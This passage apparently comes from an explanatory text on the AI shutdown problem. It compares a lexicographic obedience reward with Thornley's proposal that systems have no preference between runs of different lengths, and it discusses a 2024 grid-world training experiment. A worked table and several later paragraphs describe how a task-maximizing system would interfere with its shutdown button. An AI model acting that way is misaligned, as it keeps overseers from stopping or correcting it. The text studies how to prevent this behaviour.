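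Benavoli and colleagues keep the ranking complete in their own solution. They first show why an ordinary reward fails. Suppose the system's utility is the value of its tasks plus a bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction. The bonus must depend on what the person has asked for, and it must exceed anything the system could gain by disobeying. If the system can always take on more tasks, no finite bonus is large enough. With an infinite bonus, task value would no longer affect the total, so the system could not tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use two numbers, comparing obedience first and using task value only to break ties.

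The official rejected this kind of strict order for health and schooling, but it is easier to accept for a clear instruction to stop. Benavoli and colleagues admit that it works less well for vaguer rules. For example, a strict ban on killing could stop a robot from ever driving to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

Thornley's proposal instead removes some comparisons. A trajectory is everything a system does until it shuts down. Under the proposal, the system has preferences between trajectories of the same length, so that it works well for however long it runs, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

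Suppose a system completes 4 tasks if someone presses the button early and 10 if nobody does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It could cut the chance of an early press to 10% by giving up one task.

| Action | Tasks if it stops early | Tasks if it runs on | Chance of stopping early | Expected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Interfere with the button | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 |

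A system that maximizes the expected number of tasks it completes interferes with the button. If it instead compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long ones, it leaves the button alone, because interfering means completing one fewer task whether the run is short or long.

The missing preferences aren't enough to secure this result. Suppose the system's ranking is represented by a set of utility functions, as the official's is. Each function counts the tasks and adds some value, positive or negative, for running on. Interfering then scores higher on the functions that give running on a high value and lower on those that make it bad enough, so the two actions are unranked and the system may interfere. Thornley therefore needs a further principle, that a system with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other.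 The official's rule for lotteries doesn't include this principle, and someone who accepts expected scores for public programmes needs a separate reason, perhaps safety, to build it into a machine.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such preferences. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where the agents could affect how long each run lasted. The reward was larger if the agent collected a larger share of the coins available in a run of that length, and smaller if it had chosen the same length earlier in a series of runs. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between lengths at random.

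The experiment shows that the training method can produce this behaviour in small agents, but not whether much larger systems would learn it and keep it in new situations. As with Ines's answers, random choice can have several causes. The reward in these experiments is still a single number that is highest when the agent varies the length, so an agent might learn to value an even mix of lengths rather than to have no preference between them. It would then have a reason to influence the button whenever the chances became uneven.

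The proposal may also make systems less useful. If running out of power counts as ending a trajectory, the principle that stops a system from interfering with the button could also stop it from giving up a task to recharge its battery. The proposal relies on interference always taking at least a little time or effort, because otherwise the system would have no reason to leave the button alone.

Wentworth and Lorell's objection that an agent with gaps in its ranking has an incentive to fill them also applies here, as does Thornley's reply that such an agent can look ahead without filling them. Researchers could test for both problems by letting a trained system give up something small to change the odds of a shutdown. A system that really has no preference between earlier and later shutdown should decline, whether or not the odds are even.
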